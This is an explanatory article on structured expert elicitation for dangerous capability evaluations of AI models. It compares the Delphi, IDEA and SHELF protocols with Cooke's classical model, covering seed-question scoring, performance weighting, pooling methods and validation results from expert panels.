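# Structured expert elicitation for designing dangerous capability evaluations

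## What experts are asked to decide in a capability evaluation

Structured expert elicitation is a formal way of getting judgments from specialists, usually as probabilities or ranges, on questions that the available data cannot settle. Nuclear engineers, food-safety agencies and conservation managers all use it. People who test AI systems have taken it up more recently, to help with dangerous capability evaluations: tests of whether an AI system can do, or help a person do, something that could cause serious harm, for example with a pathogen or a cyberattack. (AI researchers also talk of "eliciting" a model's abilities, by which they mean getting its best performance out of it. That is a different activity.)

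An evaluation may use a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks for the model to attempt. It may also use red-teaming, in which specialists try to draw harmful behaviour out of the model, or an uplift study, which compares people working with the model to people working without it. The results show what a model can do, or what people managed to do with it under test conditions. Experts supply the further judgments needed to turn these results into a claim about harm in the world.

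### Why a score is not yet a risk

Carter Musheno's 2026 guide from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, compares a harmful outcome to a high gate, and an actor's money, training, equipment and access to a ladder. An AI system adds rungs, and how much they matter depends on which rungs the actor already had and which are still missing. For example, a model may explain uranium enrichment well to someone who still can't do it because they have no centrifuges.

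The inference gap is the distance between what a test measures and what it implies about harm, and it can be wide. CSIS compares two findings from biology. In one study, the odds of writing a feasible laboratory protocol were 4.7 times as high for non-experts with a leading AI model as for people with only the internet. In a trial where 153 participants did laboratory work, mid-2025 models had no significant effect on whether people completed the whole sequence of tasks.

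Murray, Barrett and colleagues at SaferAI, a group that works on AI risk management, try to fill the gap with explicit quantities in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025). For deliberate misuse, they multiply the number of actors who try, the number of attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage a successful attempt causes. A benchmark score affects the result only through someone's judgment of how it changes those numbers.

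Cheating in a pub quiz league can illustrate the dangerous case. Suppose that 50 people a year each try to cheat once, and 4% of them win a £100 prize. The league's expected loss is 50 × 0.04 × £100 = £200 a year. This is the baseline, the estimate for the scenario without meaningful AI help. If the cheats have a chatbot and 10% of them succeed, the uplift, meaning the change in their chance of success, is six percentage points, and the expected loss rises to £500 a year.

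The league's committee decides that it will not accept an expected loss above £400. This is a risk threshold, a level of expected or probable harm that somebody has judged unacceptable. With 50 attempts a year, the expected loss reaches £400 when 8% of cheats succeed. Nobody can measure that success rate by testing a chatbot, so the committee asks some experienced quizzers how good a chatbot would have to be for 8% of cheats to succeed. They settle on one that can answer 70% of last year's questions. This is a capability threshold, a level of ability in the model that triggers safeguards, such as collecting phones at the door.

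The quizzers could easily get this wrong. If a good chatbot also leads 30 more people to cheat, a success rate of 8% costs the league 80 × 0.08 × £100 = £640, and the rate that keeps the loss at £400 is only 5%. The choice of baseline matters too. Murray and colleagues compare against actors who make little or no use of AI, whereas CSIS considers what a model adds to the tools an actor already has. If 9% of cheats already succeed with a free rival chatbot, the new one might add six percentage points by the first measure but only one by the second.

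### Three jobs for experts

Experts can help specify the threat scenario, judge what a test result implies, and help set the threshold.

A threat scenario specifies an actor, a target and a route to harm, broken into steps that people can judge separately. There are far too many possible scenarios to study them all. In cybersecurity, Murray and colleagues counted 560 combinations of actor, target and attack type from standard lists. They narrowed these to combinations that were plausible given history and common sense and where language models would make the most difference, and they checked their choices with cyber specialists. They then had to decide how finely to divide each route. Small steps are easier to estimate and to match to a benchmark, since most benchmarks test narrow skills. But experts may each imagine a different way through a small step, and the combined estimates may then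 describe no attack that could actually happen.

The same team tested whether a reviewer would notice bad numbers. They sent one cybersecurity expert twelve probabilities, three of which they had falsified along with the reasons for them, and he objected to all three. This is some evidence that he read carefully, but the test involved only one person and doesn't show that his own estimates would have been right.

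Judging what a result implies is the least familiar of these tasks. Murray and colleagues ask experts to suppose that a given benchmark task is the hardest one a model can solve and that the actor has that model, and then to estimate the chance that the actor gets through a given step. The experts assume that the model solves that task more than nine times out of ten and fails or makes mistakes most of the time on anything harder. They answer for about five tasks of increasing difficulty, and the analysts interpolate between the answers so that they can turn a new model's score into an estimate without consulting the experts again. The method assumes that a model that solves a hard task also solves all the easier ones, so it is unclear where to place a model that solves some hard tasks but fails easier ones. The team treats this assumption as a simplification that later work could relax.

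Other industries state thresholds as risks. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, written for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) cite American aviation, where failures that would prevent a safe landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below one in a million. Koessler and colleagues think estimates of AI risk are still too unreliable to be the main basis for decisions. They advise companies to define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds. Expert estimates connect the two kinds of threshold. Knowledge of viruses or computer networks gives experts no special authority to decide how much harm is acceptable, and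 people disagree about who should decide.

Published capability thresholds can leave much to judgment. In March 2025 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, added a threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear development that covered abilities that could "substantially uplift" state programmes with moderate resources. Two experts could agree on every fact about a model and still disagree about whether the uplift would be substantial. Anthropic issued a substantially updated policy in February 2026, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*.

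### Why an ordinary meeting will not do

Data would be better than expert judgment, but Murray and colleagues found too few reports of AI-related incidents to support statistics, and incidents with old models may reveal little about new ones. Red-teaming and uplift studies address the question more directly, but they are expensive and each covers a particular model, so the results soon go out of date. In biology, the lack of recent attacks puts an upper bound on the baseline rate of attacks but doesn't show how much a better model would change it.

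So evaluators have to ask people, but putting them in a room together causes problems. In *The Delphi Method*, Dalkey (1969) of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, described three of them. The person who talks most sways the group, though how much someone talks has very little to do with how much they know. Much of what people say in a meeting serves their own interests or the group's and doesn't help solve the problem. People also feel pressure to conform.

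Other faults arise even when an expert answers alone. In one experiment reported in *Expert Knowledge Elicitation*, O'Hagan (2019) asked people on his training courses for the probability that a religious group in the 2011 census of England and Wales numbered more than 8 million, and the probability that it numbered more than 2 million. About 90 people saw the 8 million question first, and about 90 others saw the 2 million question first. The first group gave higher probabilities, on average, for both questions. This effect is called anchoring, and because of it, a chairman who opens by asking whether a model might double the risk probably influences the answers that follow.

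Verbal scales also cause problems. Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018) note in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* that assessors of the Great Barrier Reef mostly use grades from "Very Good" to "Very Poor", a type of scale critics consider vague and open to inconsistent use. Asking for numbers only partly solves this. O'Hagan asked course participants to imagine a taxi ride to Heathrow and give a journey time they were either 95% sure or "almost sure" they would not exceed. The average answer was about 90 minutes, whichever wording he used first. This was a single small sample, but it suggests that people take "95%" to mean only "very likely".

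Overconfidence may be partly the same problem. In some studies, ranges that people said they were 95% certain of contained the truth only about 65% of the time. O'Hagan cautions that researchers may pick quantities with surprising values because they are more interesting, which would make sensible people look overconfident.

People also tend to spread probability evenly over whatever categories they see, a bias that affects scenario-building. In an experiment that O'Hagan describes, subjects estimated the probabilities of different reasons a car might fail to start. When the experimenters folded several named causes into "all other problems", the causes still on the list received more probability. A list of routes to a cyberattack would presumably have the same effect, so whoever writes the list has some influence over the estimates.

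### The Delphi method

*An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts* (Dalkey and Helmer, 1963) is an early account of a method that the two had been developing at RAND since the 1950s. A coordinator sends every expert the same questionnaire, and they answer separately and anonymously. The coordinator then sends everyone the median and the range that holds the middle half of the answers, and the experts answer again. *Systematic Use of Expert Opinions* (Helmer-Hirschberg, 1967) describes a version with four questionnaires, in which anyone whose answer lies outside the middle half must either defend it or reconsider. The median of the last round serves as the group's answer.

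Each part of the procedure is meant to correct a fault of meetings. Anonymity reduces the influence of dominant individuals. Feedback through a coordinator keeps out irrelevant talk. Taking the median gives the group an answer without requiring anyone to give way, so the experts' estimates can still be some way apart when the exercise ends.

Delphi does not remove pressure altogether, since only the people far from the middle have to explain themselves. Answers therefore converge, which is useful only if they move towards the truth. In Dalkey's experiments they did so more often than not, though his subjects were students estimating almanac facts. Sackman (1974), in *Delphi Assessment*, also published by RAND, called conventional Delphi unreliable and scientifically unvalidated. Delphi also has practical problems. O'Hagan recalls that when the European Food Safety Authority first tried a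 version that asked for probabilities, the experts' answers clearly showed that they had either not read or not understood the emailed instructions.

### The IDEA protocol

IDEA (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate) is a Delphi method with two rounds of estimates and a discussion among the experts in between. It grew out of biosecurity work for the Australian government, and Murray and colleagues chose it for AI. *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*, by Hemming, Burgman and colleagues, gives the fullest instructions.

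In the first round each expert looks into the question privately and gives four answers, in this order:

1. the lowest plausible value;
2. the highest plausible value;
3. a best guess;
4. how confident the expert is, from 50% to 100%, that the truth lies between the lowest and highest values.

Experts give the extremes first so that they think about unusual outcomes before they anchor on a favourite number. The confidence scale starts at 50% because a lower figure would mean the expert thinks the truth is more likely to lie outside the range than inside it, which people seldom believe.

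Experts choose their own confidence levels, so an analyst has to convert their ranges to a common level before comparing them. Suppose a quizzer expects 4 successful cheats next year and is 60% confident that the number will be between 2 and 8. To get an 80% range, the analyst multiplies the distance from the best guess to each end by 80/60, which gives roughly 1.3 to 9.3. Hemming and colleagues cite evidence that asking for a confidence level and then adjusting the range reduces overconfidence.

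Next, the experts see everyone's answers under code names. A facilitator leads a discussion, picking out contrasting answers and asking what could make the true value high or low. The discussion is meant to clear up ambiguous wording and share evidence, and nobody has to agree. Each expert then makes a second private estimate, and the analyst averages the low, best and high values across the group.

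In one example from the guide, experts estimated the density of crown-of-thorns starfish on a coral reef. The first-round average was 10.16, although all but one of the experts had answered 0.50 or less. After discussion, three experts, including the outlier, changed their estimates, and the average fell to 0.32. The true figure was 0.14. The discussion improved the estimate, but using the median of the first-round answers would have improved it too.

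Applying IDEA to AI raises some difficulties that did not arise with the reef. For the probability of a single event, Hemming and colleagues leave out the confidence question, because it would ask for a probability of a probability. Murray and colleagues keep it, even for the chance that one step of an attack succeeds. That is reasonable if experts think of a success rate over many attempts, but harder to defend for a catastrophe that happens once or never. The guide also recommends withholding background information until the first round is over, to avoid anchoring experts' estimates, while the SaferAI team supplies base rates and past cases at the start. Estimating twelve probabilities at five levels of capability also means answering sixty questions, and the guide advises at most 15 to 20 in a day of face-to-face work.

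### SHELF and the search for agreement

The Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF) is a set of documents, templates and software by Tony O'Hagan and Jeremy Oakley. It is meant to help a group agree on one probability distribution, a curve showing how likely each possible value is.

About four to eight experts read a dossier of the evidence before they meet, because people otherwise rely on whatever they remember most easily. SHELF and IDEA differ at this step in which bias they prioritize avoiding. Each expert privately writes down a plausible range. The facilitator then asks them to imagine a report that the true value lies just outside it. An expert who would believe the report should widen the range. Each expert then gives a median, the value that the truth is equally likely to fall above or below, followed by quartiles, which divide each half into two equally likely parts.

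The facilitator now reveals all the answers, and the experts argue over their differences with the dossier in front of them. They have to agree on what a rational impartial observer would believe after seeing their estimates and hearing the discussion, though their own beliefs may still differ. Software fits a curve to that judgment, and the facilitator points out what the curve implies until the experts accept it.

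O'Hagan writes that in his experience groups have never failed to agree on these terms. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (Williams, Wilson and Wilson, 2020) allows that a group with two rival hypotheses may do better with two distributions. The outcome depends heavily on the facilitator. In a British health-planning exercise that O'Hagan ran, five experts agreed on a probability of 0.2 that the rate of long-term illness among the very old would rise by more than 4%, though only one of them had privately put it below 0.25. He says they had reasons but admits that the written record omits them, so a reader cannot tell whether good reasons or groupthink produced the figure. The SHELF website still suggests that an untrained facilitator who follows the documents carefully should manage competently.

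SHELF uses behavioural aggregation, in which experts reach a joint answer through discussion. Delphi and IDEA let experts exchange information but combine their final judgements with a formula, which is mathematical aggregation. If one expert puts the chance of an event at 10% and another at 50%, an equal average gives 30%, which neither expert believes. In a SHELF meeting, the same two experts would have to work out how much weight an impartial listener should give each view, and the more forceful expert might have too much influence. O'Hagan, who co-developed SHELF, prefers it but concedes that nobody can yet say which protocol captures experts' knowledge most accurately.

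Mathematical aggregation, unlike a conversation, can give some experts more weight than others based on a test. The test consists of seed questions, preferably from the experts' own field, whose answers the organisers know or will soon know and the experts do not. The organisers score each expert on these questions and can use the scores as weights when they average the experts' answers to the main questions.

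## How experts' answers are scored and combined

The best-known method for weighting experts by their answers to seed questions is the classical model, which Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, set out in 1991. Experts answer every question with a 5th, 50th (median) and 95th percentile, which are the values they think the truth has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. The analyst scores each expert on how well these probabilities match the true answers and on how narrow the ranges are.

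### Scoring the seed questions

The three numbers divide the possible values into four intervals. If an expert's probabilities are right, then over many questions 5% of the true values should fall in the lowest interval, 45% in each of the two middle ones and 5% in the highest. Call these expected shares p = (0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05). The analyst counts the shares that the expert actually got on N seed questions, s = (s₁, s₂, s₃, s₄), and calculates the relative information of s with respect to p:

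I(s,p) = s₁ ln(s₁/p₁) + s₂ ln(s₂/p₂) + s₃ ln(s₃/p₃) + s₄ ln(s₄/p₄)

This is zero when the two sets of shares match, and it grows as they diverge. The analyst multiplies it by 2N because the same mismatch is stronger evidence when it comes from more questions. If the true values fell into the intervals independently and with probabilities p, 2N·I(s,p) would approximately follow a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom. There are three because any three of the four shares determine the fourth. The expert's statistical accuracy is the p-value, which is the probability that a variable with this distribution would be at least as large as the expert's figure. A value near zero means that someone whose probabilities were right would rarely do so badly by chance.

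The score used to be called "calibration". Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, explain that this name made engineers think someone was adjusting the experts' answers, as one adjusts an instrument.

Suppose the pub quiz league asks three quizzers ten seed questions from its records, such as what the average winning score was in a past season.

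| Quizzer | True values in each interval | 2N·I(s,p) | Statistical accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| Lewis | 1, 6, 2, 1 | 2.98 | 0.39 |
| Dev | 3, 2, 2, 3 | 15.01 | 0.0018 |

For Ruth, the calculation is 20 × [2 × 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.05) + 2 × 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.45)] = 0.89. Dev's ranges should have contained the true value nine times out of ten but did so only four times.

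Ruth's 0.83 is the highest possible score with ten questions, because a perfect score would require half a true value in the lowest interval. Hanea and Nane (2021) explain this in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model* and note that a score of 1 takes at least 20 questions. Ruth's and Lewis's counts come from an example in that paper, in which two experts gave identical 5th and 95th percentiles and differed only in four medians. The expert with the lower score had those four medians exactly right. The model counts a true value that equals the median as falling below it, so the four exact medians made that expert's shares look lopsided.

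### From scores to weights

An expert who gave enormous ranges on every question would still score 0.55 for statistical accuracy if half of the true values fell above their medians and half below. The model therefore has a second score, informativeness, which is higher for narrower ranges.

To calculate it, the analyst needs something to compare the ranges with. For each question, the analyst takes the smallest interval that contains all the experts' answers and the truth, and usually extends it by 10% of its length at each end. The neutral background distribution spreads probability evenly over this whole interval. The expert's own distribution spreads 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% evenly within the four parts. If those parts take up shares r₁ to r₄ of the whole interval, informativeness on that question is the sum of pᵢ ln(pᵢ/rᵢ), and the expert's score is the average over the seed questions. (When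 the answers span several orders of magnitude, analysts use a logarithmic scale.)

For a percentage, where the whole interval runs from 0 to 100, an expert who answers 40, 50 and 60 gets an informativeness score of 1.15, and one who answers 45, 50 and 55 gets 1.76. Halving the range raises the score by only about half. Cooke (2022), in *Supplementary Information for Structured Expert Judgment*, wants the score to change slowly so that experts cannot make up for being wrong by giving narrow ranges. He reports that, within a panel, informativeness typically varies by a factor of less than three, while statistical accuracy varies by several orders of magnitude. Informativeness also depends on the other experts' answers, since one extreme answer widens the interval and makes everyone else look more precise, so scores from different studies are not comparable.

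An expert's weight before normalisation is

w = statistical accuracy × informativeness, if statistical accuracy is at least α; otherwise w = 0.

Here α is a cutoff that the analyst chooses. Dividing each w by the total makes the weights add up to one.

If the three quizzers are equally informative and there is no cutoff, Ruth gets 68% of the weight, Lewis 32% and Dev about 0.1%. Dev would have to be about 460 times as informative as Ruth to match her weight. A cutoff of 0.05 would remove him, with almost no effect on the result.

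Cooke describes three ways to choose the cutoff. The analyst can set it at a conventional level such as 0.05 or 0.01, set it low enough that every expert gets some weight, or try every level and keep the one that gives the combined distribution the best score on the seed questions. The last method typically leaves only one or two experts with any weight.

Optimising the cutoff can change the weights drastically. The supplement to *Structured Expert Judgment for Asian Carp with Out-of-Sample Validation* reports the scores of eleven specialists who judged what invasive carp might do to Lake Erie. Nine scored above 0.05 for statistical accuracy. Without a cutoff, the most statistically accurate expert, who scored 0.76, would have had about 19% of the weight, and a less accurate but more informative expert about 20%. Optimising the cutoff gave the most accurate expert all the weight. Cooke argues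 that experts without weight are not "rejected", because the smaller group already captures what they had to offer, and the study still records their reasons. But a panel that set out to represent a range of views may not expect its combined answer to come from one person.

### What ten questions can show

The usual ten seed questions separate experts only roughly. If one true value had fallen just below Ruth's 5th percentile instead of just above it, her counts would have been 2, 3, 4, 1. Her score would have dropped from 0.83 to 0.31 and her weight from 68% to 44%.

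An overconfident expert can also score well by luck. Someone whose 90% ranges contain the truth only 70% of the time has a 38% chance of giving ranges that contain at least eight true values out of ten, as Ruth did. Williams and colleagues cite a calculation by Bolger and Rowe that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration would take 1,546 judgments.

The chi-square approximation is also poor with only ten questions. A common rule of thumb is that each interval should have at least five expected observations, but with ten questions the outer two have an expected half an observation each. *Continuous Distributions and Measures of Statistical Accuracy for Structured Expert Judgment* (Rongen, Nane and colleagues, 2025) reports that an accurate expert gets an average score of 0.40 with ten questions, whereas an exact test would give 0.50.

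Cooke defends ten questions as a compromise that spares the experts' time, and says that differences within panels are usually large enough to show up anyway. This seems right for Ruth and Dev, but it doesn't help with Ruth and Lewis. Hanea and Nane say that the gap between 0.83 and 0.39 should not be taken as evidence that one expert is much better calibrated than the other, yet the formula gives the higher scorer twice the weight. An organiser who followed their advice might use the scores only to decide whose answers to include, and then weight those experts equally.

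Hanea and Nane recommend at least 15 seed questions for a workshop that lasts a day or more and has up to 35 questions of interest. Ideally, the seed questions call for predictions in the experts' own field that can soon be checked. Past facts from a neighbouring field are the last resort. They want the seed questions in exactly the same format as the questions of interest, since there's no reason to think skill at one kind of question carries over to another.

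This last condition matters for AI risk models, which often need the probability that an actor gets through a step of an attack. The usual form of the classical model handles quantities on a continuous scale. There is also a version for the probabilities of separate events, but Hanea and Nane say it has seldom been used and needs many more seed questions, and they advise against mixing the two kinds of question. Organisers could get round this by asking for a rate, such as how many attempts in a thousand would succeed, as long as they can also find seed questions about rates.

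Another limitation is that the score depends only on which interval the true value falls in. An expert whose 95th percentile is 100 gets the same score whether the truth is 101 or 10,000. Rongen and colleagues compared the usual score with four alternatives that use the exact position of the truth. These alternatives require assuming a curve between and beyond the expert's three numbers. They applied all five to 530 experts from 49 studies. With probability spread evenly between the percentiles, 27% of the experts passed at the 5% level on the usual score and 62% passed on the most lenient alternative. The lenient tests gave less weight to the tails, where overconfidence shows. Whether an expert counts as statistically accurate therefore depends partly on the test, and a test that is sensitive to the tails seems better for catastrophic risks.

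### Honest answers and good answers

If experts know how an organiser will score them, they may adjust their answers to get a better score. A proper scoring rule removes this incentive. The rule is strictly proper if experts get their best expected score only by stating what they believe.

Suppose Ruth believes there's a 70% chance that the league will catch a cheat this month. Under a quadratic rule, her penalty is the squared distance between her stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If she says 70%, she expects a penalty of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. If she says 100%, she expects 0.3 × 1² = 0.30, so she does better by reporting what she believes. If the penalty were the plain distance, she would expect 0.42 for saying 70% and 0.30 for saying 100%, so she would do best to exaggerate.

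In *Some Comparisons among Quadratic, Spherical, and Logarithmic Scoring Rules*, Bickel (2007) distinguishes a scoring rule's ability to encourage honest answers from its usefulness for judging those answers afterwards. Cooke gives the example of someone who forecasts a 50% chance of heads on each of 100 coin tosses. Common rules, applied toss by toss, give that person the same total score for 100 heads as for 50 heads and 50 tails, although 100 heads would be strong evidence that the forecasts were wrong.

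A second, more contentious example comes from Nane and Cooke (2024), *Scoring rules and performance, new analysis of expert judgment data*. Two forecasters each give 1,000 daily forecasts of rain, spread equally over ten levels from 5% to 95%. The first forecaster's probabilities match how often it rains at every level: when the forecast is 45%, it rains on 45% of days. With the second forecaster, it rains on 1% of days at every level below 50% and on 99% of days at every level above. The quadratic rule gives the second forecaster a much better score (0.18 against 0.34, where lower is better). Nane and Cooke treat this as a failure of the rule, because the second forecaster's probabilities are badly wrong.

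Whether it is a failure depends on how the forecasts will be used. Someone who carries an umbrella whenever the forecast is above 50% would make the right choice on 99% of days with the second forecaster and on 75% with the first. But in a risk model like SaferAI's, an expert who says 45% for something that happens 1% of the time would inflate the expected loss 45-fold. Putting statistical accuracy first makes sense for that purpose.

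The classical model's combined score is strictly proper only in a limited sense. The proof holds in the long run, as the number of seed questions grows, and assumes that experts regard the questions as independent and that the cutoff is above zero. It also concerns average probabilities, not each separate answer. With ten questions, Ruth could guarantee counts of 1, 4, 4, 1 by giving one absurdly low range, one absurdly high range, and eight very wide ranges with the median deliberately off to one side. She would score 0.83 every time, about twice what an honest and accurate expert can expect. The wide ranges would reduce her informativeness, but perhaps not enough to cancel the gain.

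### Three ways to pool distributions

Once the experts have weights, equal or not, the analyst combines their distributions. The classical model uses a linear pool, which is a weighted average of the experts' probabilities. If expert i has weight wᵢ and gives the value x a density of fᵢ(x), the pool is f(x) = w₁f₁(x) + w₂f₂(x) + … + wₙfₙ(x). The result is a mixture, so drawing a value from it is equivalent to picking an expert at random, with probabilities equal to the weights, and then drawing a value from that expert's distribution.

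A geometric pool multiplies the experts' densities, each raised to the power of its weight, and rescales the result so that the total probability is one. For the earlier pair of experts, at 10% and 50%, it gives 25% instead of 30%. Geometric pooling favours values that all the experts find credible. Williams and colleagues note the serious drawback that if one expert gives a value zero probability, the pool does too, whatever the others think. This would be dangerous in a panel on rare catastrophes.

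The simplest method is to average each quantile across experts, first the 5th percentiles, then the medians, then the 95th percentiles. In the last step of the IDEA protocol, the analyst does essentially this by averaging everyone's low, best and high values.

Quantile averaging can produce much narrower distributions than linear pooling. Suppose one expert answers 5, 15 and 25 for some percentage, and another answers 40, 50 and 60. The table shows the results of both methods when the experts are weighted equally and probability is spread evenly between each expert's percentiles.

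| | Linear pool | Averaged quantiles |
|---|---|---|
| 90% range | 6 to 59 | 22.5 to 42.5 |
| Median | 35 | 32.5 |
| Probability that the truth is between 25 and 40 | 1.4% | 68% |

Each expert gave less than a 2% chance that the true value lies between 25 and 40, but averaging their quantiles makes that range the most likely.

The reason is that the width of the averaged range is just the average of the experts' widths. Here both ranges are 20 wide, so the averaged range is 20 wide too, and it would stay 20 wide if the second expert had answered 400, 410 and 420. The disagreement disappears from the result. Cooke (2022), in *Averaging quantiles, variance shrinkage, and overconfidence*, expresses this with variances. For two equally weighted experts with means μ₁ and μ₂ and variances σ₁² and σ₂², the variance of the linear pool is

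(σ₁² + σ₂²)/2 + (μ₁ − μ₂)²/4.

The variance of a linear pool is the average of the experts' variances plus the variance of their means, so it grows as the means move apart. The variance of a quantile average has no term for the spread of the means, and it never exceeds the average of the experts' variances. For two equally weighted normal distributions with means of 15 and 50 and standard deviations of 6, the linear pool has a standard deviation of 18.5, while the quantile average and the geometric pool each have one of 6.

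There are good arguments for a narrower combined distribution. McAndrew, Wattanachit and colleagues (2019), in *Aggregating predictions from experts*, describe a proof that a linear pool of well-calibrated distributions is always too spread out. Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Winkler (2013), in *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?*, show that averaging quantiles gives the same mean as averaging probabilities but always a lower variance. They argue that averaging quantiles can produce the better forecast even when the linear pool is already overconfident.

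But the proof assumes that experts are well calibrated, and most are not. The extra width of a linear pool helps correct their overconfidence. Cooke tested both methods on the seed questions of 49 panels. The averaged quantiles failed a test of statistical accuracy at the 5% level in 28 panels, while the equally weighted linear pool failed in two. In one panel on oil, the linear pool scored 0.88 and the averaged quantiles scored less than one in a billion. Cooke's own method relies on linear pooling, so he has an interest in this result, but that is unlikely to explain such a large difference. The results suggest that an organiser who follows IDEA should keep each expert's distribution and combine them in a linear pool, at least when the experts disagree.

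Cooke accepts quantile averaging for interpolation. For example, experts may have judged how widely a pollutant spreads at 10 km and 20 km from its source when someone needs a figure for 15 km. A linear pool of the two judgments could be more uncertain than the judgment at 20 km, which would make no sense. The SaferAI team needs a similar step when a new model's score falls between two benchmark tasks the experts considered. Averaging quantiles seems suitable for interpolating between one expert's answers to two tasks, even if it is a poor way to combine answers from two experts.

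### Medians, means and mixtures

Decision-makers often want a single number. Cooke (2008) remarks that point estimates require a loss function, which specifies how bad an error of each size would be. The median is the best choice if the loss is proportional to the size of the error, and the mean is best if the loss grows with the square of the error.

Suppose the league asks how many extra people would try to cheat if they had a chatbot. Ruth is almost certain that the number is 10, Lewis that it's 20, and Dev that it's 900. The committee weights their answers equally. Each extra cheat costs the league £8 on average. The median of the mixture is 20 people, or an extra loss of £160, and the mean is 310 people, or £2,480. The chance that the extra loss exceeds £400 is one in three.

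All three figures are correct, but they suit different purposes. A risk threshold stated as an expected loss requires the mean, even though nobody on the panel expects 310 cheats and the figure depends almost entirely on Dev's answer. A threshold stated as the probability of a loss above some level requires the whole mixture. The median is a middling outcome, useful for planning an ordinary season, but it may not reflect a one-in-three chance of disaster. It can also fall in a gap between the experts' answers, as the median of 35 did in the earlier example.

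Averaging the experts' medians is risky when their answers differ by orders of magnitude. For the same 49 panels, Cooke measured each forecast's error as a fraction of the true value. With equal weights, the average error was 1,472 for the average of the medians and 3.8 for the median of the experts' combined distribution. A few very large errors account for most of this gap. The geometric means, which such errors affect less, were 0.63 and 0.43. *Expert Forecasting with and without Uncertainty Quantification and Weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) also concludes that it is better to combine the distributions first and then take the median.

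When a risk model multiplies several estimates together, the product of their medians is not generally the median of the product. Multiplying the means gives the mean of the product if the quantities are independent. But if the conditions that lead more people to attempt an attack also make each attempt more likely to succeed, multiplying the means will understate the expected harm.

### Shared evidence

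Experts in one field read the same papers and hear the same talks, so they tend to be wrong together when the evidence is misleading or the truth is unusual. Nane and Cooke show this for a 2018 panel on ice sheets, in which 20 experts answered 16 seed questions. Nane and Cooke recorded where the truth fell in each expert's distribution. Differences between questions explained 55% of the variation, and differences between experts explained less than 2%. On one question, the truth was at or below the 5th percentile for 15 of the 20 experts. If the experts had been accurate and their errors independent, we would expect this for about one of them.

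Adding experts to a panel reduces error less when the experts tend to make the same mistakes. If each expert's error has variance σ² and any two errors have correlation ρ, the average of n experts' estimates has an error variance of σ²[1 + (n − 1)ρ]/n. With a correlation of 0.5, the variance is 0.55σ² for ten experts, which is higher than the 0.5σ² for two independent experts. With a hundred experts, it is still about 0.5σ².

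When experts agree, the right combined answer also depends on whether they relied on the same evidence. Suppose two experts both start from a 10% chance that an attack would succeed, and each then sees evidence that raises the figure to 30%. The combined answer should be 30% if they saw the same evidence, but about 62% if they saw independent pieces of evidence. Linear pooling, geometric pooling and quantile averaging all give 30% in both cases, because they use only the experts' answers and not the reasons for them.

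The classical model's weights don't solve this, since the analyst scores each expert separately. If Ruth brought a friend who copied all her answers, her opinion would carry 81% of the weight instead of 68%, even though the friend added no new information. McAndrew and colleagues list correlated experts among the main open problems in the field and say there is no established theory for combining expert opinions.

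Organisers can at least ask experts what they based each estimate on and look for people who draw on different sources. Group protocols make experts' sources more alike, because everyone reads the same dossier or hears the same arguments. This may well improve each person's estimate, but when answers move closer together after a discussion, analysts should not treat the agreement as independent confirmation.

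## Validation studies of expert panels and performance weighting

Whether weighting experts by their seed scores improves a panel's answers is an empirical question. In 1976 the US Defense Intelligence Agency began using experts' probabilities, but according to Cooke and colleagues it dropped them a few years later because nobody had validated them. Panels that use the classical model provide better evidence for validation, since each one produces answers to seed questions along with the true values. Cooke and Louis Goossens published the data from the 45 studies completed by 2006. Researchers call this collection the TU Delft database, after Cooke's university.

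The early studies varied widely, with 4 to 77 experts and 5 to 55 seed questions each. Colson and Cooke therefore assembled a second collection from 33 studies done between 2006 and March 2015. These had 4 to 21 experts and 7 to 17 seed questions each, and their organisers documented them better. By 2019 the second collection had grown to 49 studies, on subjects including volcanoes, airport safety and the effect of Brexit on food prices.

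### How accurate the experts were

Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019), in *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation*, counted 516 experts in the 49 panels. Only 133 of them, about a quarter, passed the conventional 5% test by scoring above 0.05 for statistical accuracy. An expert whose probabilities were right would fail this test about one time in twenty. The journal version covers 530 experts, with a similar result.

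Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert Elicitation*, report that in the first 33 panels more than half of the experts scored below 0.005 and about a third below 0.0001. For comparison, a well-calibrated expert's 90% ranges would have about a 0.2% chance of missing five or more true values out of ten. These were established specialists answering questions from their own fields, so knowing a subject evidently doesn't make someone good at stating how uncertain they are about it.

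About four in five of the 33 panels had at least one expert who passed, and about two-thirds had two or more. Within a panel, the best expert's score was generally at least 10,000 times the worst expert's.

If specialists in AI misuse resemble these experts, an organiser who consults only one will probably get ranges that are too narrow or in the wrong place. Pooling several experts helps a lot, even with equal weights. In the same 33 panels, the lowest statistical accuracy of any equally weighted pool was 0.04, although most individual members failed.

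Panels that work remotely may do worse. Colson and Cooke left a large World Health Organization project out of their set of 33 studies. In that project, 72 experts served on 134 overlapping panels and answered remotely. They performed less well than the experts in the 33 studies, most of whom met an analyst in person. Colson and Cooke think the remote format could be the reason but did not test this directly.

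### Testing the weights

The simplest test of performance weighting is in-sample. The analyst calculates weights from the seed questions, combines the experts' answers, and scores the combination on the same seed questions. The usual measure is the combined score, which is statistical accuracy multiplied by informativeness. On this measure performance weighting beat equal weighting in 32 of the 33 panels. (It won in 31 when Colson and Cooke used a version in which an expert's weight varies from question to question.)

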